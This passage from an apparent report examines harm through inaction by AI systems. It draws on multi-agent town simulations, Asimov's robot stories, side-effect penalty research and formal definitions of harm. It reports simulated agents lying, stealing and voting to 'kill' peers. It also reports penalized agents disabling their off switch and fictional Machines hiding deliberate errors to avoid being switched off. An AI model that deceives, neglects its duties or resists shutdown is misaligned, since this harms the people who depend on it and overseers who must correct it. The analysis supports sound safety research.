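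A safeguard against omissions has to act when the agent doesn't. A short program could have recharged any agent whose energy fell below 20% and who had a credit left. The agents' tool for setting up daily routines might also have worked. If the agents had run out of credits, neither would have been enough, and the program would also have needed to alert a person.

Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people read these results. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes it as a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. The company recommends stronger safeguards, and an experiment that ends in arson and extinction is good publicity for it. This is more a reason to distrust the interpretations than to doubt that the deaths happened in the simulation. The company also focuses on agents that break rules, so it says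 little about the GPT-5-mini town.

### How far to trust one run

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and show one run of each. They say the general behaviour was the same every time, though the numbers varied, and they decline to rank the models. They don't say how many runs they did. If they did three, and the GPT-5-mini town died out each time, its true chance of dying out could still be as low as 37%, because a town with that chance would die out three times in a row about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With five runs, the lower limit would be 55%. The ten deaths in a single run add little evidence, because the agents shared a model and depended on each other's votes.

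The published counts also conflict. Emergence AI gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the agent-by-agent table in Akkil and colleagues adds up to 237. In one passage, the agent Flora sets 56 fires in that town, but the table lists 28. Errors of this size don't affect who was alive at the end, but they make any argument from small differences between towns unreliable.

The researchers chose cheap, fast models because ten agents running for 15 days make many requests. GPT-5-mini is a small version of GPT-5, and the Grok model was a "non-reasoning" version, which answers without working through a problem first. Agents in the town are more likely to survive if they plan several days ahead, so the two extinctions may reflect this choice of models more than anything general about AI agents.

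### A second round with stronger models

Emergence AI published a second experiment in September 2026. It ran eight towns for 16 days, seven with one model each and one with a mix of models, according to La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma*. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, two Chinese models and a French one.

The GPT town did much better this time. A Bulgarian report, *Нова притеснителна симулация*, states that every town ran for more than two weeks except Grok's, which ended on the fourth day when its agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate. The smaller model was therefore probably a large part of the problem in the first GPT town. But the agents using a newer Grok model died out as quickly as those using the old one, so a newer model doesn't always fix the neglect. Running for more than two weeks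 also doesn't show that a town did well, since the first mixed town ran to the end with three agents left.

In the second round, the researchers introduced shocks, including phishing attacks and a false report that lawmakers were about to shut the towns down. Barkley reports that agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" one of the agents. Shocks like these should make survival harder, which makes the GPT-5.5 town's two weeks more impressive. But because the two rounds differed, they don't show how the old and new models would compare in the same conditions.

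In the second round, agents developed their own jargon, which could make omissions harder to spot. The researchers could not understand about 55% of messages in the Gemini town, 50% in the GPT town and more than 40% in the Claude town. The Chinese and French models stayed much easier to follow. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, told La Nación that being able to observe something does not mean being able to understand it. An operator might therefore be unable to tell from the agents' messages whether anyone has ordered a repair. Checking whether the repair has happened, for example by measuring a water level, avoids this problem because it doesn't require understanding the messages.

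The jargon in the GPT town included "clean null", which came to mean a verified absence of a signal. The agents used the phrase 863 times and treated such absences as evidence. This is a good idea as long as the absence has been verified. To verify it, the agents have to know how many signals to expect, as TCS did when it detected the American emergency call failure in 2014.

### A city with people in it

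The agents in these towns neglected themselves, and no human depended on them. The result could overstate the danger to a real city, because developers train language models mainly to help users and the towns had none. A model that lets its own simulated energy run out might be much more careful with a hospital's power. The result could also understate the danger, because each agent saw its own need on a gauge at every turn, and many needs in a city have no gauge. The imagined city controller would see the level in a water tower, but not the condition of a caller who has had a stroke and cannot give his address.

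The town therefore tested the easier part of the controller's work, which is responding to a need that the designers foresaw and displayed. GPT-5-mini failed at this, which is a good reason not to trust it with the harder part, responding to a need that nobody has told it about. The Claude agents succeeded, but that doesn't show whether they would respond to a need of the second kind.

The agents also had many distractions, because their instructions encouraged them to explore, publish, make scientific discoveries and hug each other. A controller that handles water, power, traffic and ambulances would also have competing demands, though different ones. In an emergency, the urgent demands could keep it from a task due in three days, such as ordering more chlorine. The GPT-5-mini agents may have died because they neglected this kind of task.

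Failures can also unfold much faster in a real city than in the simulated town. An agent had 48 hours to recover after running out of charge, while a power grid can collapse in a minute and a half. But engineers would leave the fastest work to conventional automatic equipment. A language model would more plausibly plan maintenance, order supplies and decide which crew to send, and the simulated towns are more relevant to that slower work.

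A small change to the experiment would let it measure neglect of others directly. The researchers could add ten simulated residents who cannot act for themselves and who need water, heat and medicine that only the agents can deliver. Half the towns would display the residents' needs as percentages, and in the other half the agents would have to visit or ask to learn them. The number of residents alive after 15 days would measure neglect, and the difference in survival between the two groups of towns would show how much the agents depend on having those needs displayed.

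## Writing a rule against harm through inaction

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". Asimov said he added the second half because of a satirical poem by Arthur Hugh Clough, which includes the lines "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive". In his stories, robots cause trouble both with this clause and without it. Researchers who try to define harm mathematically also have difficulty with inaction, because they can't say that a machine harmed someone by doing nothing until they decide what it should have done, or how well off the person should have been.

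### The First Law with and without its second half

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), people at a research station on an asteroid work in radiation that is safe for them for short periods but destroys robots almost at once. The robots keep rushing in to rescue people who are in no danger, so the station gets some robots whose First Law only forbids injuring people. The robot expert Susan Calvin realizes that such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone, because it would know that it could still catch the weight in time. The robot could then decide not to catch it, and the shortened law wouldn't forbid that either, because the robot would be doing nothing.

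In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called Machines run the world's economy and follow the full law, which they have extended from individuals to humanity. Small errors in their plans keep harming people who want to get rid of the Machines. Calvin concludes that the Machines make these errors deliberately to protect themselves, because humanity would suffer without them, and that they hide this to avoid resistance. People have everything they need but are no longer in charge. In one of Asimov's later novels, a robot admits another problem with a duty to humanity as a whole, which is that "in practice, we could never decide" what would injure humanity.

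The rule for sepsis alerts explains both stories. An alert is worth sending if the risk is above *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is how bad a false alarm is and *M* is how bad a miss is. Under the full First Law, preventing harm outranks any order, so a needless rescue doesn't count as bad if it injures nobody. *F* is then zero, which makes the threshold zero, and the robots act on the slightest risk. Without the inaction clause, *M* is zero, so the threshold rises to 1 and a robot never has to rescue anyone. A workable rule has to count both interference and neglect as bad, so that *F* and *M* are both above zero.

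### Penalties for side effects

AI safety researchers have put a lot of work into machines that do too much. In reinforcement learning, developers train a program, the agent, by giving it a numerical reward for good results. If they reward it only for crossing a room quickly, it may smash a vase on the way, because the reward doesn't mention vases. Developers can't list everything an agent might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, therefore subtract a general penalty for changing the world:

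$$\text{total reward} = r - \beta \, d(s; s')$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state of the world after the agent acts, *s′* is the *baseline* state that *s* is compared with, *d* measures the difference between them, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable *β*, the agent walks around the vase, which takes only a little more time. It still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty.

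The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. This baseline fails when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. With this baseline and either of the two main penalties described below, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, which would be a permanent change.

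An *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. An agent with this baseline leaves the sushi alone, but it may undo its own good work. In another simulation, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reached the end and broke. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. The vase would have broken without them, so an intact vase counted as a change they had made.

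*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one moment. The agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and has no reason to put it back. The paper also lists as an advantage that this baseline "ensures that not acting incurs zero penalty".

The simplest form of the stepwise baseline has the loophole that Calvin found. When the robot lets go of the weight, nobody is hurt. A moment later the weight is already falling, and the robot gets no penalty for doing nothing because doing nothing is the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt. They solve it by projecting two futures in which the agent does nothing more, one with the vase on the belt and one without, and penalizing the agent immediately for the difference.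 This closes the loophole for dangers the agent creates, but if somebody else had dropped the weight, the agent could still let it fall without penalty.

The two main penalties measure how much a change affects what the agent could do next. *Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in how easily the agent can bring about each possible state *x* of the world:

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

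*R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the world is already in state *x*, lower if the agent would need many steps to get there, and 0 if it can't get there at all. |*S*| is the number of possible states. Because of the max, only losses of reachability count. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could get back to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases drew the same penalty as breaking one.

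*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, measures the effect on a set of other goals that the agent might have had:

$$\text{penalty}(s, a) = \sum_{i} \big|Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing)\big|$$

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The goals don't have to be sensible. In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects, presumably because a broken vase or a blocked corridor makes many goals harder to achieve.

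This penalty counts gains as well as losses, because developers need to be able to switch the agent off. An agent that avoids being switched off can still pursue all its goals, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from doing so. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for lost options or lost utility disabled their off switch, while agents penalized for any change did not.

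### A reservoir that loses a tenth of its capacity each day

Suppose that a reservoir is 60% full and loses 10 percentage points a day unless a pump holds the level steady. An agent can run the pump, but its developers reward it for finding leaks in the pipes, and the reward doesn't depend on the water level. The water can represent options, because the agent can let water out but can't put it back. The table shows the agent's total penalty over three days, at one unit a day for each percentage point of difference from the baseline.

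| Baseline | Any change counts: pump on | Any change counts: pump off | Only losses count: pump on | Only losses count: pump off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Inaction | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inaction baseline sets the comparison levels at 50%, 40% and 30%. An agent that leaves the pump off matches them and receives no penalty, although the reservoir has lost half its water. If any difference from these levels counts, an agent that keeps the reservoir at 60% receives penalties of 10, then 20, then 30. With the stepwise baseline, it receives a penalty of 10 each day.

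A penalty on losses alone avoids penalizing the agent for pumping, but it also fails to penalize the agent for neglecting the reservoir. If running the pump takes even a little time away from finding leaks, the agent will leave it off. This penalty also brings back the problem with the off switch.

Only the starting-state baseline penalizes neglect, and partly by luck. If engineers drained the reservoir to repair a crack, the same penalty would give the agent a reason to stop them, as in the sushi example. If the reservoir had been at 20% in a drought when the agent started, the agent could keep it there without penalty.

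Developers may not intend the penalty to make the agent pump, and could instead reward it for maintaining the water level. This works only for needs they think of, and only if the reward is large enough. With *β* at 1, a reward of 8 a day would not outweigh the stepwise penalty of 10 for pumping. Developers added the penalty because they expected to forget things, but it only protects people from damage they forgot to forbid. It doesn't help when the agent neglects a duty because they forgot to assign it.

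The advice for setting the size of the penalty has the same gap. Turner and colleagues multiply theirs by a factor *λ*, which they say loosely expresses how wrong the designers think their reward might be. The more they doubt it, the less the agent does, and in these simulations agents with *λ* above 1 never finished their task. This approach is reasonable for a robot that might break things in a factory. But if the designers of a care system suspect that they left out something people need, making the system less likely to act won't supply it.

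Neither team's published tests included a person who would be harmed unless the agent did something its reward didn't mention. One of Turner and colleagues' simulations penalized the agent for stopping a pallet on its way to a person, on the principle that an agent should not interfere with changes already under way. But a care system exists largely to interfere with such changes, for example a falling water level.

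### Comparing with something other than inaction

Krakovna and colleagues recognised part of this problem. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. If the penalty is based on a comparison with doing nothing, the agent can spill coffee without being penalised, because a crash is no better. They suggest comparing with a car that follows the road, but note that such a baseline is hard to define without referring to the particular task.

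Like a driver on a winding road, the imagined city controller must keep acting to prevent a disaster. If it does nothing, the grid fails within minutes and people die in a fire. A penalty that counts only losses relative to that outcome would allow almost any damage the controller did while keeping the power on. A penalty that counts any change from that outcome would count each hour of normal service as an enormous side effect.

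A later paper, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), restates attainable utility preservation with a designated action as the baseline instead of inaction. For the reservoir, the developers could designate "keep the pump running", and the agent would then receive a penalty of 10 for each day it neglected the pump. But the developers would have to know that the pump matters, and if they knew that, they could have included it in the reward.

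Human judgment might fill this gap. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Kosoy to compare an agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. If the engineer on duty would have noticed the falling level and run the pump, the baseline stays at 60%, and the agent receives a penalty of 60 for three days of neglect. This works even if the developers never thought of the reservoir. But how well the baseline works depends on the human's chance to respond. In the San Francisco blackout, a car that referred every decision to a remote assistant would have waited in the queue for most of the evening.

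The baseline should also be set in advance. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which treats the risky actions of AI agents somewhat as an insurer would, fixes a safe default for each action in a contract, so the operator can't wait to see the price and then pick a convenient default. Care systems need the same protection, because after an accident everyone involved has an interest in what counts as normal. The contract's default suits care systems less well, because it is the action that serves the same purpose while committing the agent to the least in the outside world. For an order to send an ambulance, that might be a draft for a dispatcher to approve, and the patient would wait until someone read it.

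### Two definitions of harm

Side-effect penalties measure change, which may be good or bad for people, so a rule about harm has to measure how people fare instead. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that the European Commission's proposal for an AI Act used the words "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and that people consulted on it had asked for a definition. Philosophers had no agreed definition to offer. The philosopher Bradley had called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it.

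Two teams published formal definitions of harm in 2022. Both use a *causal model*, a set of equations that describe how each thing in a situation depends on the others. With such a model, one can calculate what would have happened if a machine had acted differently.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. If a system takes action *a* in circumstances *x*, with outcome *y*, the harm is

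$$h = \int_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar a, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

where *ā* is the default action, *y\** is an outcome that it might have produced, and *U* measures how well off the person is. The formula takes each outcome the default might have produced and asks how much better off the person would have been. It counts zero if they would have been no better off, and weights each answer by its probability.

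For example, suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because anyone who dies after receiving it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills a fifth of the patients who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1 deaths per patient.

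Beckers and colleagues use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An event harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below the default level.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

They call the harm strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something worse. An event can be one action or omission, or several combined.

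Omissions can cause harm in combination. Suppose that water reaches a hospital only if two controllers each open a valve, and both leave their valves shut. If only one had acted, the hospital would still have had no water. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the two omissions together caused the harm, and each is part of the cause. An investigator could get the same result with Richens and colleagues' formula by treating the controllers as one system whose default is to open both valves. But an investigator who applied either definition to each controller separately would find that neither had done any harm. The same reasoning could be used to defend the Spanish power plants, since none of them could have prevented the blackout alone.

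### How the choice of default decides the answer

Both teams discuss a case in which Alice considers giving Bob a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Bob would have been better off with the clubs, but hardly anyone would say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues treat not giving the clubs as the default action, which makes the harm zero. If Alice works in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is that she hands over the clubs, and keeping them harms him. Beckers and colleagues reach similar conclusions by changing the default utility. They add that a waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

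The same applies when someone dies. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment with a passer-by who has no duty to help. Both patients die untreated. The passer-by's default is not to treat, so the harm is zero. The doctor's default is to give the standard treatment. If that is Treatment 1, which had a 60% chance of curing the patient, the harm is 0.6 deaths.

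An omission is therefore harmful under Richens and colleagues' definition only if the default includes the missing action. Leaving the reservoir's pump off for three days does 30 points of harm if the default is a running pump, and none if the default is an idle pump. Richens and colleagues accept that their formula can be used to calculate the size of the harm but not to choose the default, and they leave that choice to whoever applies the formula. They compare it to a drug trial, where doctors have to decide whether to test a new drug against a placebo or an older drug.

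The choice of default matters more when a system gives extra weight to avoiding harm. Richens and colleagues let designers set this weight, and apply it to doses of aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia. In their model, the best dose falls from 19.3 mg a day with no extra weight to 17.3 mg with a weight of 100. The default is no drug, so a patient whose symptoms last longer because of the lower dose doesn't count as harmed. This matters little here, because in the model slightly lower doses work almost as well and do much less harm. For a care system, the same reasoning would favour cutting back a vital service whenever it carried a small risk.

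If the default is that a service continues, stopping it counts as harm. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects to get back $100 on average, give or take about $100. An AI assistant that dislikes risk may cancel the investment and return her $80. If the default is to leave the money invested, the expected harm of cancelling is about $51, from cases where she would have got back more than $80, and the expected benefit is about $31, from cases where she would have got back less. The difference is the $20 she loses on average. If the default is to cancel, the assistant can cancel the investment without harming anybody.

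The result also depends on which actions the model includes, so a missing warning can't count as harm if whoever draws up the model leaves warnings out. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead. Its rules give the driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over, but it will crash in eight, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him. The manufacturer's model has only two actions, hitting the fence and doing nothing. Under that model, the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. His model includes an alert, and under it the car strictly harmed him.

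### A duty to follow procedure or a duty to achieve a result

If the default action is whatever the specification requires, a system that obeys its specification never harms anyone under Richens and colleagues' definition. The definition then excludes all harm that results from a faulty specification. The wind and solar plants in Spain kept to a fixed power factor, as their rules required, so by this standard they did no harm in the blackout.

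Beckers and colleagues make a similar objection using the example of a doctor who prescribes a medicine that causes a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the patient's original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, but if following clinical guidelines is the default, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues discuss almost the same case and choose no treatment as the default, though they admit that the standard treatment is a tempting choice. One could similarly choose active voltage control as the default for Spain. That gives the right answer, but only someone who already suspects that the rules were wrong would have a reason to choose it.

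A default level of well-being avoids this difficulty. An investigator who takes "homes have power" as the default doesn't have to know in advance which action would have kept the power on. They can look for any action in the model that would have done so, including some not listed in the rules.

But this counts too many omissions as harm, as Richens and colleagues show with another version of the golf clubs example. Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob, which she would not have dared to do if he had been holding a golf club. Eve certainly harmed Bob, so the default has to be higher than his position after the robbery. But by that default Alice harmed him too, because she could have prevented the robbery by giving him the clubs, even though she owed him nothing and knew nothing about Eve.

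The two definitions therefore create different duties, at least in their simplest uses. The one based on a default action gives a system a narrow duty to do what people expect, while the one based on a default level of well-being gives it a wide duty to prevent any harm it can. The argument over which definition is better is partly about how wide a machine's duties should be.

A broad duty to prevent harm can lead a system to intrude on people's lives. A city controller that had to prevent every death it could would have a reason to listen for falls in people's homes and to lock their doors during a storm. Because the city depends on it, the controller might also resist anyone who tried to switch it off, as Asimov's Machines did.

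A rule that only forbids causing harm can permit neglect. In *Designing robots that do no harm*, Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023) consider a surgeon who could try to save a patient's limb with a risky operation. Taken alone, the principle of doing no harm favours not operating. In medicine, a separate principle of helping patients can outweigh it. Hutler and colleagues criticise Asimov's First Law for blurring the two principles, although they don't think the line between them is always clear.

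### A bounded sphere of responsibility

Hutler and colleagues propose giving each robot a "sphere of responsibility" based on its task and abilities. Within that sphere, doing no harm can require the robot to act. For example, a care robot that can't climb stairs is not responsible for preventing a fall on the second floor, but it may be responsible for calling an ambulance if it can detect the fall.

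They also argue that inaction can cause harm directly once a machine has taken on a task. If a surgical robot leaves a sponge inside a patient, it has caused the infection that follows, and it would be odd to say the robot merely allowed the infection. The argument is strong when applied to care systems, because they have nearly always taken on a task that people once did. The reservoir, for example, needs the agent because nobody else watches the pump any more.

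The duty to prevent harm also has limits. Hutler and colleagues think a robot may have to stop a small child from swallowing something, but may have no such duty to a competent adult who chooses to take a risk. Under that exception, Asimov's robots would not have had to protect the people at the research station from radiation, since those people knew about it and had chosen to work in it.

Designers could write such a sphere into a rule by combining a default level with a list of permitted actions. Beckers and colleagues' definition makes this fairly easy, because it compares what a system did only with alternatives in the model. Suppose the agent must keep the reservoir above 40%. It may run the main pump, run a standby pump or call the engineer on duty, but it may not cut off customers. The table applies this rule to four cases in which the level falls to 30%.

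| What happened | Could a permitted action have kept the level above 40%? | Harm through inaction? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent left a working pump off for three days | Yes, running the pump | Yes |
| Both pumps broke down, and the agent called nobody | Yes, calling the engineer | Yes |
| Both pumps broke down, and the agent called an engineer who could not come | No | No |
| Only cutting off a district would have saved the water | No | No |

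In the third case, the city has still lost its water, and somebody may have harmed the city by employing too few engineers. The rule only establishes that the agent did everything it could within its limits.

Calling a person is the most valuable item on the list because it covers needs the designers did not foresee. The man having a stroke, who could not give the imagined controller his address, needed someone to notice that something was wrong. The rule "If a call doesn't fit the procedure, pass it to a human dispatcher" would have been enough. Hutler and colleagues also want robots to recognise when to hand a decision to a person.

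Deciding whose safety the sphere includes is harder. If Waymo defined its cars' task as carrying passengers safely, the sphere would leave out the patient whose ambulance a stopped car delayed in San Francisco. But the car itself was blocking the ambulance. Hutler and colleagues' argument about unfinished tasks can be extended to this case, because a car that enters a road has taken on the task of leaving room for others.

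A maker who defines a machine's task also defines the limits of its duty, and has an interest in keeping that duty narrow. The law can set a minimum, as Australia does by requiring phone companies to connect emergency calls. Hutler and colleagues offer another check, the Partnership Principle, under which a person may work with a robot only if they reasonably believe that it won't violate the person's own moral or legal obligations. The researchers apply the principle mainly to health care and don't claim that it holds everywhere.

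If the principle also covers software, designers can find duties they might otherwise forget by asking what the people who did the job before were obliged to do, including things nobody wrote down. In Arkansas, a nurse who saw that a patient couldn't reach the toilet alone could grant more hours of care. Under the principle, the state could not have dropped that duty by giving the nurse's job to a formula.

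This method is limited because a machine may do things no person has done. No human dispatcher has also controlled a city's water and power, so past practice can't settle whether the city controller should cut power to some homes to keep a hospital's pumps running. Hutler and colleagues argue that society should decide such trade-offs through democratic institutions. Otherwise, the programmers will decide them when they write the list of permitted actions.
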